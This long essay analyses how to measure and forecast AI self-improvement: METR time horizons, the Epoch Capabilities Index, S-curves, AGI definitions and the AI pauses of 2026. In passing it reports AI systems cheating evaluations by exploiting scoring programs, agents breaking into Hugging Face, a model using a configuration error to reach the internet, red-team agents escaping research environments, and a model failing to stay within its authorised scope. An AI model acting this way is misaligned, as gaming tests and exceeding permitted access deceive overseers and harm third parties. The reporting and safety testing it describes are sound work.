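Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Since human researchers are expensive, the company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. The table shows how much progress four groups of teams might make on the same problem in two imaginary outcomes.

| Resources | Chips hold research back | Labour can replace chips |
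|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| Four times the labour | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Four times the computing power | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Four times both | 3 | 3 |

The last row gives λ. If four times the resources bring three times the progress, then 4 to the power λ is 3, so λ is about 0.8. The middle rows show how well one input can replace the other. To decide between Whitfill and Wu's two answers, the company would also have to test the winning ideas on a model close to its largest. If ideas that won in the teams' small experiments reliably worked at full size, a shortage of chips would matter much less.

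Measuring β takes longer, because it describes how much less the same effort achieves as the field advances. A company could keep one AI model unchanged as a standard researcher, give it the latest training code and the same computing power each year, and record the percentage improvement it made. If efficiency had risen eightfold since the first test and the improvement had halved, then 8 to the power β would be 2, and β would be about a third. The company would have to check that the old model could still understand the new code. Otherwise, it could mistake the model's difficulty with the code for evidence that new ideas were getting harder to find.

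Such measurements would hold only for the range they covered. Ord stresses that a loop can look explosive for a while and then fade, or the reverse. The company would therefore have to repeat the measurements and record how long each round of the loop takes. Chen and colleagues say that measuring self-improvement well enough to guide policy is the most neglected part of the field.

The full experiment would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies first ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. People judge their own speed badly, as METR's trial with programmers showed, but managers who already divide a budget between salaries and chips probably have a better idea of the answer than anyone outside the company.

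## What trend lines can and cannot show

Until companies run experiments of this kind, most forecasts of superhuman AI will extend curves of past progress. Forecasters rely mainly on two curves, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen for years, but neither was designed to measure systems that outperform people.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores are hard to translate into useful work.

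METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and the 50% horizon is the length h at which that curve crosses 50%. The chance of completing a task of length t is

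$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where b sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

METR's first estimate of h for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the model's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a b of about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by a third each time the task length doubles. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

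*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists most of the horizons in the table. The last comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as Faisal (2026) describes it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
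| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In the November update, it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. A forecast depends heavily on which rate it uses. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, so the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one.

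### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. In the method behind it, which Epoch AI presents in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

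If α is 0.2, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. Ten more points of capability raise its score to 88%, and another ten raise it to 98%. On the index, the step from 88% to 98% is therefore as large as the step from 50% to 88%. This corrects for scores bunching together near the top of a test, but it makes the result depend on the formula.

According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*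 (2026).

The two curves roughly agree. Each doubling of METR's 80% horizon has coincided with a rise of about five ECI points, so a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months. Progress in programming raises both measures, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

A short stretch of either curve can mislead. The ECI record rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Anyone extending that trend would have forecast almost no progress, but the record rose 36 points over the next 27 months. The index may also make the later speed-up look broader than it was, since Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

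### Where the measurements give out

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its test includes tasks the model can do and harder ones it can't. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

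There were too few tasks even at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range that determined the best models' horizons in late 2025. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a random 14 will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. Descriptions of the tasks were also public, so a company could have trained its models on similar ones.

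Cheating made METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol almost meaningless. A model cheats if it exploits the scoring program instead of doing the task. The estimate was about 11 hours if such runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. If estimates double every four months, that gap represents about a year and a half of progress.

The November update added much longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Paying ten people $150 an hour to each complete the same 2,000-hour task would cost $3 million. METR therefore has to estimate how long many of the long tasks take, and an error in those estimates would change the slope of the curve.

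Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, says many of them are contrived and the sample of human testers is small and biased. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. These objections mostly concern the height of the curve rather than its slope. If the true horizon is a tenth of the measured one, models are about 3.3 doublings behind the measured curve, or a year at the current rate. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

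Ramez Naam raises the more serious objection that the slope is wrong too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that AI reaches 80% success on real work only for tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark trend implies tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that trend between June and October.

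OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough data for a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula implies that the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are extrapolated beyond the data, but they agree with Naam's. OpenAI's agents may therefore have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. OpenAI warns that staff may also have changed which tasks they give the agents.

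Progress is even harder to find in work that requires judgement. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Exponentials and S-curves

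The S-curves typical of finite systems start like exponentials and flatten as they approach a ceiling. The simplest S-curve has the formula

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of L. Long before t₀ the curve is almost the same as the exponential

$$L\,e^{r(t - t_0)}$$

and dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives

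$$\frac{1}{1 - y/L}$$

At a tenth of the ceiling, this ratio is 1/0.9, so the exponential is only 11% higher. The last column of the table converts the gap to a delay, assuming a trend that doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | The exponential is higher by | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2 days |
| 10% | 11% | 18 days |
| 25% | 33% | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 100% | 4 months |
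| 90% | 900% | 13 months |

Nobody could detect an 18-day delay in a series where new records arrive months apart and a single estimate can range from 5 to 66 hours. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown and because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. It found that an exponential fits the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The fit supports the exponential as a description of the past but is weak evidence about when growth will end.

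A ceiling could also be too high to matter for a long time. If horizons level off at 10,000 hours, or about five years of work, the curve will still look exponential at 1,000 hours.

### Clock speeds and transistor counts

The growth in processor clock speeds looked like a solid trend in 2000. Intel's 8080 ran at 2 megahertz in 1974, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 1,900-fold increase. If that rate had continued, processors would now run at nearly 1,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6.

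A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to

$$V^2 f$$

where V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, so they could raise the speed without overheating the chip. By about 2004 they could hardly lower it any further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. Intel had expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 gigahertz.

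The number of transistors on a chip kept growing despite many predictions that it would stop. Gordon Moore, who described the trend in 1965, projected it only to 1975. Engineers later doubted that light could print features smaller than about a thousandth of a millimetre, but chip makers found ways to print much smaller ones. They also changed the shape of transistors and joined several pieces of silicon into one processor.

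Clock speed depended on one physical mechanism that had no good substitute. Chip makers could add transistors in many ways and had customers willing to pay for the research. Some of this is easier to see in hindsight, but a forecaster can still usefully ask how many independent methods keep a trend going and whether any is about to run out.

By that test, AI progress looks more like transistor counts, because it draws on larger training runs, better algorithms, new data and better tools. But the recent speed-up may depend heavily on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of companies' computing budgets. Its share can rise tenfold from 1% to 10%, and tenfold again to 100%, but no further. The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared so far. At some companies, reinforcement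 learning already uses at least as much computing as the first stage of training, yet METR's November update still puts growth at about tenfold a year.

Lists of successful trends are poor evidence that a new trend will last. Suppose any trend has an 80% chance of surviving each decade. Of 100 trends, about 33 will still be going after 50 years. A chart of those 33 would make technology trends look durable, although each still has a one-in-five chance of stopping in the next decade. A list of clock speeds and other trends that stopped would mislead in the opposite direction. AI benchmarks have a similar problem, because researchers tend to build tests that models will soon pass, and they tend to stop reporting tests that every model passes.

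### Scales that end at the human level

A percentage score can't exceed 100, however good the system is. A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it depends on how long a task takes people, so it can't be measured for tasks that no person or team can do. The ECI could keep rising with harder benchmarks, but someone has to write them and know which answers are right.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that always represent the same amount of ability. Whether progress is accelerating can therefore depend on the choice of scale. For the same set of models, ECI scores rise by a steady 14 points a year, while time horizons grow exponentially.

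Some measures work above the human level. Elo ratings compare players with one another, so they can rank two Go programs that both beat every person. Mathematicians can count the previously unsolved problems that AI solves, but the problems vary too much in difficulty for the count to be an even scale.

Money is another possible unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend about $2,500 on each 1% speed-up. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. If AI achieved more than people at every budget, the horizon would be infinite, but researchers could still compare two AI systems by their improvement per dollar.

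### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and sometimes the same forecaster has done both. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached two to three hours, and a model passed eight hours about six months later. He then underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

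Ajeya Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the longest time horizon was about 40 hours.

Assessments of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, differ widely. Its authors found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. METR found a doubled pace of research at Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that AI can do reliably. These assessments are compatible because the first concerns benchmark results and similar indicators,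 the second concerns the speed of one company's research, and the third concerns the dependability of AI at work.

Panels of experts have tended to underestimate benchmark scores. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2.3%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to substantially underestimate progress.

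Predictions of general AI have recently moved the other way, toward later dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system went from around 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026. Both errors make sense if AI learns to pass tests faster than it learns to do everything else.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

Forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive partly because they define it differently. Metaculus has one question about "weakly general" AI and a stricter one about general AI. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical job.

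| Forecasters | What the system has to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass several tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass harder tests, including the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 |
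| Institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

On Metaculus, changing the definition alone adds four years to the forecast. The institute's dates also assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be later than 2050. All of these definitions are less demanding than the one Genewein and colleagues use for ASI.

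Forecasts of specific tasks are easier to compare. In a paper that the magazine Exame covered in September 2026, 22 researchers wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. METR's latest trend would reach 500-hour tasks, or about three months of work, around the end of 2027. Neither date accounts for the difference between benchmarks and OpenAI's real tasks.

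### What researchers said they were watching

The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed more about how clear the path to automated AI research was than about whether AI could do it. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But 16 doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, and 11 mentioned limited computing power as a possible constraint.

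Academics attributed some of their scepticism to their surroundings. One described it as a cultural norm, and another said that anyone who brought up the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. Company researchers had seen earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong, though some participants pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies. A count of opinions therefore depends partly on how many participants work in academia and how many work at companies.

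The interviews are more useful for what participants thought would change their minds. Several pointed to METR's curve, and one company researcher thought a 40-hour horizon was perhaps five doublings away. At the old rate, five doublings would have taken almost three years, but METR's November update puts the best model at about 40 hours after little more than a year. People still choose the main research directions at Anthropic and OpenAI, however. Fifteen participants had distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI, which the evidence so far supports.

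## Why a plausible path is not an inevitable one

A forecaster who studies such curves may conclude that superhuman AI is likely within a few years. Other people, and sometimes the forecaster, then repeat this as a certainty. They leave out a condition, forget that likely steps can fail, or describe human decisions as if nobody controlled them. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they conclude that the path is impossible because the people who describe it are uncertain, excited or have a financial interest in it.

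### Forecasts that lose their conditions

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and many later forecasts include a similar condition. After METR's November report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI would probably become able to take over AI research completely during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes this forecast along with an announcement by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Kokotajlo kept a hedge but left out the condition. His group wants an industry-wide pause, so he clearly thinks people could still prevent the explosion, but someone who saw only that sentence might not think so.

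If A is the arrival of such a system, the forecast without the condition is

$$P(A) = P(A \mid \text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{no slowdown}) + P(A \mid \text{slowdown})\,P(\text{slowdown})$$

Suppose outcome A has a 60% chance if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, A's overall chance is 45%. If the chance of a slowdown is only 5%, A's overall chance is 57.5%, so leaving out the condition "if nobody slows down" hardly matters. But the 5% is a claim about politics and business, and a trend in benchmark scores is not evidence for it.

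A forecast's wording can also change when others report it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, "if science continues undisrupted". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* leaves out the condition and reports a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of all occupations, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

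METR's tentative estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled went through a similar change. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse inferred that if the doubling was real, Anthropic had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But that definition requires full autonomy, which METR didn't find. The post's title also sounds more certain than its text, which mentions only "possible superintelligence".

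### Five likely steps

Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and criticises people who treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. But he writes that after such automation "you quickly end up with a TED-AI or a traditional ASI". TED-AI is the AI Futures Project's name for a system that could automate all white-collar work. Getting from automated research to either system would take several steps that could fail.

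Suppose that superhuman AI requires five things. AI has to keep getting better at long tasks, acquire good research judgement, and speed up its own improvement enough to matter. Chips and electricity must not run short, and nobody must stop the work. If each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

Someone who finds every step convincing may therefore be wrong to find the conclusion convincing.

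Yudkowsky named arguments of this kind the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. He argues that almost anything looks improbable if you divide it into enough stages and multiply their probabilities. He thinks people forget that later stages become more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, hesitate to give any stage a probability near 100%, and overlook other ways to reach the same result. His example was a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won the nomination.

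Correlation between the steps can raise the chance that all five succeed. If AI progress is equally likely to be easy, with a 95% chance of success at each step, or hard, with a 65% chance, then each step on its own has an 80% chance. All five succeed 77% of the time in the easy case and 12% in the hard one, which averages to 44%. Once four steps have succeeded, progress is probably easy, so the fifth has a chance of about 90%. Multiplying the five 80% chances gives 33%, which is correct only if the steps are independent or if each 80% already takes the earlier successes into account.

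There may also be several routes. If three independent routes each have a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.33)^3 \approx 70\%$$

The table assumes three routes with five steps each and an 80% chance of success at each step. In practice, the routes share some steps. For example, larger models, new algorithms and large groups of AI agents all need chips, and a government could stop all three at once.

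| Steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 33% |

Sceptics have used long chains of probabilities too. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied ten conditional probabilities, from building cheap robots to avoiding war, and got 0.4%. Ten steps at about 58% each would give the same result, while 80% each would give 11% and 90% each would give 35%. Multiplying is the right method if every step is necessary and every probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but with ten steps, modest errors in the same direction can change the answer almost a hundredfold.

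### Decisions described as natural forces

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He didn't say the same of the harm. Lockwood quotes a line from the same essay in which he rejects "claims that the danger is inevitable". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* goes further, concluding that AI's leading developers increasingly believe the singularity's "event horizon", the boundary of a black hole past which nothing can return, "is already behind us". The same article notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing.

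Historians call the idea behind such language technological determinism. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a version of it in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought technology followed "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His evidence was that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that inventions rarely leap far ahead of existing knowledge. AI fits this pattern fairly well, since several companies have reached similar abilities within months of one another.

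But Heilbroner limited his claim to a period when "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". People can therefore change the condition his determinism depends on by building up those agencies.

In *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), the historians Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx distinguish hard determinism, in which technology itself causes social change, from soft determinism, in which it acts alongside economic, political and cultural forces. "The car created the suburb" sounds like hard determinism because it leaves out the officials who built the roads, the banks that lent money for houses and the families who wanted gardens. Forecasts of AI can leave out decisions in the same way. For example, effective compute grows partly through investment, which investors could decide to stop.

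Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will eventually exist, "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". The conjecture is plausible, because over a long enough time somebody will probably try anything useful. But it doesn't specify when a capability will arrive, who will develop it first, or which safeguards will exist by then. Bostrom argues for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Someone can accept the conjecture and still think that superhuman AI could be a century away if people chose to wait.

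### Precedents of restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace objected that people worried about AI had dismissed a slowdown without seriously considering it. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, often without a treaty or much drama. For example, the US drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although the infection killed about half a million people a year.

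| Technology | What people held back | Why the precedent is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering | Biologists stopped some experiments in 1974 | Most resumed under safety rules after a conference in 1975 |
| Human cloning | Nobody is known to have cloned a person, though a cloned sheep was born in 1996 | Few people would gain much from it |
| Edited embryos | Scientists broadly agreed not to start pregnancies with them | He Jiankui did so in China in 2018, and went to prison |
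| Biological weapons | Most countries have banned them under a treaty from 1972 | The Soviet Union signed it and ran a huge secret programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them, while President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 by the 1970s | Countries that had them built thousands more |

These cases show that people don't always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence that people would hold back AI, because AI makes money at every stage, whereas cloning a baby would make almost none. AI also has military uses, and a rival can copy software more easily than a uranium plant.

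AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because the largest training runs need huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make. But if algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, training a model to the same capability will take only 1/243 as much computation in five years, so a limit on chips would have to become much stricter over time or it would only delay the work.

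### The belief that rivals will build it anyway

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Their argument doesn't require anyone to want the race. Suppose that two companies value the possible outcomes like this:

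| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies would prefer that everyone slow down. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Slowing down is therefore better only if q is above 2/3. If both companies put q at 50%, both race, as each feared the other would. If both put it at 80%, both slow down, even though they value the outcomes the same way in each case.

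If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, so trust wouldn't help and only an enforceable rule could change the result. The employees' statement suggests that many people in the industry think they are in the first situation, where better ways to verify what rivals are doing could be enough.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the German army gave up on building one for that war, and by late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb. The project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left for that reason. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie has described Moore's law as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers also acted on expectations about their rivals, planning their research to keep pace with the law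 because they expected competitors to do the same.

Trump used a version of the argument after Anthropic's share sale in November, saying that if communities refuse permission for data centres, the builders will "go someplace else" and might even build in space (NDTV Profit, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risks depends on people's choices, but he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Whether it is undesirable is a question of values and risks. But Amodei and a few other people help determine whether it is feasible through their own decisions, so his prediction that it is infeasible helps make it so.

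ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tests the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't train on the leaders' outputs, copy methods that have already worked and avoid the leaders' mistakes. If the leaders slow down, there is less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This seems a fair answer to the claim, though it covers only moderate slowdowns. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

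### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training.

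OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before resuming training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found further flaws in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

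OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks |
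| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with a newer version out by late November |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

On 12 September, Amodei called for a general slowdown in the rate of AI improvement, though not a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Two days later, Trump rejected the idea, saying that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. At a summit in China in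 November, he promised to oppose "any form of robust regulation", as Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports. He later told NBC that he and President Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards were good, but HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* notes that they hadn't defined "minimal".

On 30 November Amodei revealed the six-week delay to pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman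 called the same day for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely.

These events can be read as evidence that the people closest to the technology can influence its development and stop parts of it when they choose. Rival companies paused profitable work, found faults and fixed them. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are following.

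On the other reading, the pauses did little to slow the race. Anthropic continued smaller experiments during its delay. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait after every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait by about two months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving in fog near the Grand Canyon.

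Amodei made his first appeal while METR was inside Anthropic gathering evidence for its finding that the pace had doubled. KSL and other news outlets stressed the contrast. It is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the appeal failed, because METR compared the past year with earlier ones and most of the acceleration came before the appeal. METR's visit also ended in October, before the six-week delay became public. Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2027 would be a better test.

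The pauses are good evidence that companies can interrupt training, but much weaker evidence that they can slow the whole industry, which none of them has tried for long. The pauses also don't show whether the methods could produce superhuman AI. If it never arrives, that could be because the methods are limited or because people decided to stop, and only the first reason would mean the path had been implausible.

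### Hype, uncertainty and commercial motive

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains about Anthropic's warnings, "I have heard this song since 2019". The blog points out that nobody outside the company can check the original training date or the new one, and that Anthropic released its latest products shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November. The share sale raised $81.3 billion. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Trump has also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them.

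These are reasons to give the company's statements less weight, but they aren't evidence that the statements are false. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that AI will soon automate AI research, and the company says that it will. If the company would say so whether or not it was true, its statement isn't evidence either way, and our estimate should stay at 30%. If it would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, our estimate should rise to about 39%. The statement should lower our estimate only if the company would be more likely to make it when it was false.

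A company's motives can also give reasons both to believe its claims and to doubt them. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed the training delay and warned that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge of self-interest and praises Amodei's honesty, but honest people can be wrong about the future. Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's character is better, such as ARC Prize's tests or a proof checked by several independent programs.

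Earlier hype is also a poor guide to later progress. A year after OpenAI researchers' false claim about Erdős's problems, AI systems were producing new proofs of famous results. Soon after GPT-5 came out, Ege Erdil of the AI company Mechanize told Transformer that models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. That judgement now looks wrong, but he may still be right that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder.

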